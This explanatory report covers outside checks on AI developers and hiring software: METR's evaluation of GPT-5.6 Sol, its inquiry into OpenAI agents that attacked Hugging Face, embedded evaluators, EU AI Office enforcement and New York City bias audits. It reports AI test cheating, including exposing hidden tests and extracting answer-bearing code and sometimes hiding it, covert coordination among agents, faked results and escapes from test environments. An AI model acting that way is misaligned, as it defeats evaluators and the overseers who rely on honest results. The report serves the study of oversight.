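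Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in a trial submission that revealed the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR then had to decide how to score those attempts, and the decision matters a lot. In a simplified, invented example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. With *b* fixed at 1, the horizon is 16 hours times the number of successes, divided by the number of failures.

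| Score for a cheating attempt | Invented case | METR's estimate for Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 4 successes, 6 failures: 10.7 hours | About 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 4 successes, 3 failures: 21.3 hours | About 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Success | 7 successes, 3 failures: 37.3 hours | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheats as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting them as successes treats skill at breaking a test as skill at the work. It also produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, because a model that passes almost everything leaves too few failures to show where its success rate drops. Leaving the cheats out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which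 is why that interval extends past five working years. All three methods also depend on METR noticing the cheating.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots, which should make that person doubt the scale.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That evidence is reasonable, but relying on it makes the conclusion less independent than the measurement would have been.

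### What to tell a lawyer, an engineer and an executive

METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. Both sides informally understood that this review was meant to catch confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, so a lawyer should not let a company describe it as an audit.

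An engineer needs to know how Sol reached the hidden tests and the source code when it cheated, because her own tests may have the same weaknesses. She also needs to know that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. If she compares Sol with another model, she has to apply the same scoring rule to both.

An executive mostly needs to know which claims the evidence can't support. An invented note to her might read: "METR couldn't put a reliable number on Sol, so please don't use 11 or 270 hours in the launch. They think it's roughly level with the best models. Sol also cheats a lot and sometimes hides it, and customers will notice that before they notice the benchmark." The note omits the intervals but includes the finding that might change her plans.

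### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

METR's next large job was to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the record: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

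The two sides first agreed on seven questions, according to Redwood Research. Six resembled questions METR had proposed the day before in a post on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that the full inquiry METR had in mind, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

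OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators could learn little from that sample about agents that had joined the discussion but not the attack. After they pointed out the gap in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search.

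Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could read all of this in six days. The investigators had AI agents search and summarise the transcripts and pick out passages for people to check. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators' agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that their own agents had lied.

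The staff did some checks that didn't rely on the summaries alone. They tried to match each of 100 random messages to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

Their main findings were that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate although they were supposed to work separately, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. The agents had been cooperating to trick the automated system that scored their test, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents could already generate the answers, which supports this reading, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained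 them.

The investigators could not question the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use. Most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and around 7% contained faked results, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. Agents had broken into OpenAI's systems before the company copied the messages, so the investigators could not rule out tampering, though they thought it unlikely. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims.

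OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and proposed a law to compel access after sufficiently serious incidents.

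### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

Negotiations over that last promise were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

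Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic plans three levels of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. One is with Apollo Research, which will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge because they are brief, limit whom the evaluators can talk to, and don't cover whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI describes them as a first phase. METR says its assignment at OpenAI is narrower than the one it had proposed.

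The table compares these terms with those of earlier work, including a pilot that Reuters described in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Work in 2026 | Outsiders | What they can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR, working remotely | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
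| Pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, under escort | Internal code, documents and some staff | Broad public summary; OpenAI could redact it without the researchers saying so |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | Three investigators | Transcripts, messages and nine researchers | OpenAI could redact; the investigators could say whether it mattered |
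| Anthropic, from October | Six METR staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| OpenAI, from November | Six Apollo staff for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Evaluators' terms have improved, especially at Anthropic, but the companies grant them voluntarily. No law requires these reviews, whereas New York City requires bias audits of hiring software.

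### Does closeness cost independence?

METR's experience with Sol is a good argument for seeking access inside AI companies. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But a future model that appeared to misbehave less might only have learned to hide it. METR says that tests before release can't settle this, and that doing so takes deep access to a company's internal systems. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, as listed in its *Featured Research*. The developers could not edit those reports, but METR learned nothing about how they used the models internally.

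In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR's investigators explain that their work relies on good relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they admit that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences might have been blunter if the investigators had expected no further invitations.

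METR works closely with Anthropic but has still criticised it. In May 2026 it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report on automated research and found that the conclusion was not adequately supported (METR, 2026). Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism of its reasoning, though METR was not asking it to stop a launch.

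Financial ties may be a bigger problem for other evaluators than for METR. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it used roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in the Hugging Face investigation.

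Six people also can't see everything at a company with thousands of staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasts METR's team with the resident examiners at large banks, who have rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

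Evaluators also rely on employees talking to them, which OpenAI may have made harder. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

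## Enforcing a law on AI models: the European AI Office

The European AI Office, a department of the European Commission in Brussels, can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and seek fines against the company that made it. These powers come from the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 August 2026. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

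The Act has separate rules for models and for the systems people build with them. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose AI model because it can do many kinds of work, while a bank's complaints assistant that runs on it is an AI system. The Office supervises the companies that supply the models, called "providers" in the Act, while national authorities supervise most systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office also supervises systems whose maker supplies the underlying model.

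Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

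### Who works there

Just before enforcement began, the Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. The other teams mostly do work such as promoting research and innovation, so about half the staff deal with enforcement. News reports of a much smaller regulator, such as Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, usually count only the safety team.

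The best description of the jobs is the European Commission's July 2026 call for applicants, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*. It offers about 40 contract posts for 2027 if the EU budget allows, so it describes the staff the Commission wants to add.

| Job | Work on a case | What the Commission asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | Builds and runs tests of models, analyses possible breaches | Skills in areas such as model evaluation, security, auditing or social science |
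| Legal officer | Investigates possible breaches, gives legal advice, helps write guidelines | A law degree and two or three years' work on EU digital, competition or product safety law |
| Operations specialist | Sorts messages from providers, tracks deadlines, flags inconsistencies | Experience of coordinating projects or running office procedures |
| Paralegal | Keeps the case file, drafts documents, reads evidence first | A relevant diploma and two years' experience |

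Technology specialists and legal officers work together in case teams. The Commission's 2026 recruitment call asks both for skill in "translating complex technical ideas into clear language". In 2024 the Office was looking for policy officers who could "translate findings into actionable policies", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). The 2026 call has no separate profile for policy officers, and the lawyers and technologists share that work.

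The new staff get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. A separate legal officer vacancy from the European Commission (2026) also includes a nine-month probation period. Applicants must be EU citizens and know two official EU languages. The Office also employs temporary agents and experts on loan from national governments.

### Pay and recruiting

Legal and policy officers could expect to earn about €4,100 to €8,600 a month in late 2024 and pay little tax. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, gives a range of $55,000 to $120,000 a year for recent vacancies. Anthropic offered its policy design managers far more that year, and technical staff at the leading developers can earn more than a million.

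Pay is only one of the Office's hiring problems. Transformer reports that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The citizenship rule excludes many specialists, and the Commission is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. The UK's institute has no citizenship rule for most technical jobs, and at least two of the Office's staff moved there in 2025. The Office then had more than 125 employees and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, but it had only 145 the following July.

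The senior posts were slow to fill too. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on reporting by Politico. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy and mobile roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Simon Möller, who leads the work on AI safety, came from Google. The pairing makes sense if Delescluse knows how to get a decision through the Commission and Möller knows how developers work, but the arrangement depends heavily on keeping people like Möller.

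The Office took even longer to find its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced his appointment in summer 2026. The job paid well above the officers' range, with basic pay of about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024).

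A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms, also advises the Office. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing among their fields. Under the Act, the panel can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, which gives the Office a reason to investigate, but the panel can't order a company to do anything.

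### One duty in four documents

The Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them. That duty is restated in several documents before anyone at the Office reads a company's answer, and its meaning changes in the process.

Article 55 of the Act requires a provider to evaluate its model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model do harm. The wording is vague so that it can outlast any particular test, but an evaluator couldn't work from it because it contains no test, score or number of days. It also doesn't require outside testing. The Act's preamble mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

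The Code of Practice fills in much of the law's detail. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it for the Office, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. It appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the law.

During the drafting, companies complained that the experts were asking for more than the Act did, and Meta gave that reason when it refused to sign. Campaigners and some members of the European Parliament, by contrast, objected when the third draft moved threats to fundamental rights to a list of risks that companies only needed to consider. The final Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also requires signatories to search for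 other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, though companies can dismiss these more easily than the four it names.

The Code also requires that evaluators try to draw out everything the model can do, and that they have enough time and access. Providers must bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. But signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and must give their reasons.

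A company's framework sets that pass mark. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, for example, are much more useful to an evaluator than the phrase "state of the art".

But those thresholds concern only catastrophic harm, while the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society. OpenAI's safety framework also no longer covers persuasion, although manipulation is one of the Code's four risks. Tests that satisfy OpenAI's internal procedure could therefore still fall short of the EU requirements, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document for regulators, has to cover the rest.

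The Office uses a **request for information** to ask companies how they are meeting the duty. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the Office asked the largest companies how they had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. She described outside testing as an obligation under the AI Act, which is a fair summary for companies that signed the Code. A lawyer for a company that didn't sign could answer that the obligation is in the Code and not in Article 55. The Office would then have to argue that state-of-the-art evaluation now includes testing by outsiders.

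A request has legal weight that the Code lacks. It must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In reply, though, the Office receives a company's description of its own testing. OpenAI could truthfully answer that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but the Office would learn much more by asking what their contract let OpenAI keep out of METR's report.

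### How a case team might read an answer

In a hypothetical case, a developer replies that "an independent organisation evaluated the model for cyber risks before release". The operations specialist logs the answer and notices that the developer skipped question 14, about the evaluators' access.

The technology specialist wants to know which version of the model the evaluators tested, for how long, and whether the safeguards were on. The legal officer rewrites the specialist's questions so that the company can't answer with a general assurance. She replaces "Was the testing thorough?" with a request for the contract, the dates of access and the evaluators' full report. She also cuts two questions the specialist asked only out of curiosity, because the Office has to explain in the request why it needs each item.

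The documents show that the evaluators had four days with an earlier version. The technology specialist thinks that was far too short, but the legal officer points out that Article 55 sets no minimum. Somebody therefore has to explain what a competent evaluator would have done with more time and what the company probably missed. The specialist spends the next week writing that explanation, which becomes the centre of the case.

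### From advice to enforcement

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. His law firm represents providers before the Office, so he saw it from their side.

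Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to take increasingly serious steps. It can request information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then require changes and, in extreme cases, restrict a model or take it off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million.

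The first requests went out in late August, on Saturday the 29th according to Mondaq or Monday the 24th according to Mätzler, whose date is more likely given his clients. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material and had not joined the Office's informal talks. A provider could therefore avoid some formal questions by talking to the Office early.

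Lawyers' accounts leave some doubt about how binding the first requests were. Mondaq describes requests under the Act as legally binding, but adds that companies need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system. Mätzler reports that the first requests about models were titled "Simple request for information". Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August. The largest companies answered the first requests, so the question has not yet mattered for them.

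On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

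Any such case will have to deal with the Act's general exemption for research and testing before a model's release, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is plausible because the risk management the Act requires starts well before a model goes on sale, but it is untested and the companies have strong reasons to fight it.

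### Can so few people question the developers?

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, counts only about 35 people working on enforcement. She told Soares that these staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. If the Commission fills all 40 of its planned posts, those two units will have about 110.

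The Commission says the Office can call on Abate, the Scientific Panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. The Commission is also building secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). METR advises the Office too, but some METR staff now work inside Anthropic, so the Office has to be careful about what it asks them to judge.

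The AI Office's power to demand documents helps its small staff most. A case team can write a question in an afternoon that takes a company a month to answer, and the company can be fined for a false answer. The UK's AI Security Institute has many technical staff but can't compel anyone to reply.

But someone still has to notice what is missing from the reply. Uuk describes a November open letter in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Checking takes a lot of specialist time, and the safety unit's 38 people also have to read reports, draft questions and talk to providers.

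Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from Virkkunen herself. She said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, so more Commission staff would solve only part of the problem.

Critics also disagree about what the Office's staff should work on. In Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis*, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned against assigning all of them to cyberattacks and loss of control. She wants the Office to cover the full range of risks. Touzet worries that it will neglect biological weapons because nothing visible has happened yet. Both fear that headlines will determine its priorities. With so few specialists, a long case about escaped agents would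 probably delay work on biological weapons and on the wider range of risks.

The Commission, not the case team, decides whether to impose a fine, and its leaders have to consider the reaction in Washington. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million in July under a different law. The New York Times reported in September that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical damage, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Office's lawyers and technologists could build a strong case against a developer and still wait months for approval to act on it.

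## Checking hiring software by law: New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to choose among job applicants to have an outside auditor test the software for bias every year. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software.

### What an employer must do

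The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to give a candidate a score, category, ranking or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. The city's final rules, reproduced in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore covers a program that picks which applicants get an interview if nobody considers anything else, but not a score that counts exactly as much as a recruiter's opinion.

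An employer who uses such a tool to hire or promote people in the city must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it
- publish a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses

The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

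The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

No one who helped build, sell or use the tool may audit it. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the software's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

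### The calculation

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 50 men and 30 women for interviews. The selection rates are 50% and 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the ratio is 1 for men and 30/50 = 0.6 for women.

An American employment lawyer would immediately notice that 0.6 because of the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's generally counts as evidence of a discriminatory effect. The federal agency for employment discrimination has described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). An employer may be able to justify a ratio below 80%, and a discrimination claim can still succeed when the ratio is higher.

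Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example may keep using its software as long as it publishes the 0.6. The law's supporters expected publication to lead to fairer software, because applicants could avoid employers with bad results and those employers would press vendors to improve. But publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish.

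### The judgements left to the auditor

Software can do the arithmetic for a bias audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that their audit firm, Eticas.ai, built for the New York City law. Most of the difficulties they report concern the data and the choice of measure.

The auditor calculates ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. In the city's worked example, with 2,571 applicants, the ratio for women is 0.979 and the lowest for any racial group is 0.84. For Native American women it is 0.789, but only 17 of them applied and the software selected seven. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must give a reason and publish the group's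 size and selection rate. Leaving out these ratios avoids alarming people over one applicant, but the smallest groups may never get a ratio.

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor must report how many and leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change a group's selection rate. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the true rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

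Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/140, or 32%, and their ratio 0.64. If it selected all 40, the women's rate would be 61% and they would be the favoured group. Neither extreme is likely, but the published 0.9 doesn't show this uncertainty.

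An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers if that employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. When there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. Two employers can set different pass scores in the same software, so a pooled ratio may not describe either of them well.

When software scores candidates without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Filippi and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1. But the top 20 scorers could all be men, so an employer that interviewed only those 20 would interview no women.

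### Looking for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other 253 weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Others may have sent notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for the jobs. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer has broken the law.

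The law's definition makes it easy for employers to fall outside it. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, lawyers told ION Analytics that clients had dropped their audits after the final rules appeared, reasoning that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. As a result, two employers can use the same software when only one needs an audit.

Of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. The software may be mostly fair, but employers may also be withholding bad results. Auditors said in interviews that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many tools on the market would fall below 0.8.

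Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so the chance that at least one is low is greater than the chance that any given ratio is. Information about applicants' sex or race was missing in 83% of the audits. In the worst case, where all the applicants with missing information belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the others, 28% could be. Some auditors who used test data had generated random scores, which don't show how the software treats real people.

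### What auditors say about the job

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts and found four kinds of service. Some firms prepare a client's data and records for an audit, some carry out the audit, some also advise on reducing bias, and some certify that another firm did the audit properly. One firm may sell several of these.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor should give advice. Some saw no conflict, while others refused to call themselves auditors because they advised clients. Two said the wider advice paid better than the audits. Some employers had used another department of the same company to do their audits, although the city's rules bar anyone who works for the employer from doing them.

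Much of an auditor's work is persuasion. The vendor usually holds the data, but the law puts duties only on the employer, so the auditor has to talk the vendor into sharing it. One interviewee described being "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients claimed that their software couldn't be biased because they had never recorded anyone's sex or ethnicity. Another had no data on gender and assumed an even split, because the American population is about half women.

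An auditor could also cheat, because the rules give little guidance on how to sample the data. The same interviewee said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A reader of the published summary couldn't detect this.

Groves and colleagues conclude that the law has fallen far short of its aims, though their interviewees saw some benefits. One said audits had led clients to document their AI systems and given non-technical staff a say in how their companies use them.

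### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Two firms with an interest in the subject have summarised it: DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, and DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits.

City staff reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt of DCI in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 17 violations are unproven,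 but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

Non-experts could find many of the mistakes in these audits. An impact ratio can't be above 1, because each group is compared with the most selected one, but Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits they reviewed. In 86%, they couldn't find the date the employer began using the software, which the law requires employers to publish. A reviewer with a checklist and a calculator would catch both problems. Judging whether a data sample is suitable or an auditor is independent takes more training.

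The city had a formal workbook for such reviews and a technology office that could have helped, but the agency's staff used neither. The missing skill was partly translation, since somebody needed to turn a legal requirement into questions about a table of numbers and recognise when to call a specialist. The agency blamed limited resources. Its labour office had 43 staff at the end of 2025, including 13 investigators and 18 lawyers, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Worker Protection Metrics*, and received 2,494 complaints that year. The figures don't show who handles hiring software.

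Few complaints arrived. The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

Better training would fix some of this, but other weaknesses come from the wording of the law.

| Weakness | What could fix it |
|---|---|
| Staff miss errors in published audits | Reviewers who can check ratios and data, with help from the technology office |
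| Complaints go to the wrong place | Clear instructions and trained call handlers |
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | A definition based on what the software does, whatever weight the employer gives it |
| Nobody has a full list of audits | A duty to file each audit with the agency |
| Vendors can refuse to share data | Legal duties for vendors |
| Publishing a bad ratio invites a lawsuit | A pass mark, or some legal protection for employers that publish |

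The agency controls only the first two rows. The others matter more for the overall result, because the 32 companies had all published something, and even perfect reviewers would have learned nothing about the employers that hadn't.

Sources disagree about whether the agency could have looked for those employers without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that it may act without a complaint. The law's text doesn't require a complaint, but it also doesn't mention a right to demand an employer's records. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints, saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it received so few complaints that it would have had difficulty seeing any.

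### From hiring software to AI developers

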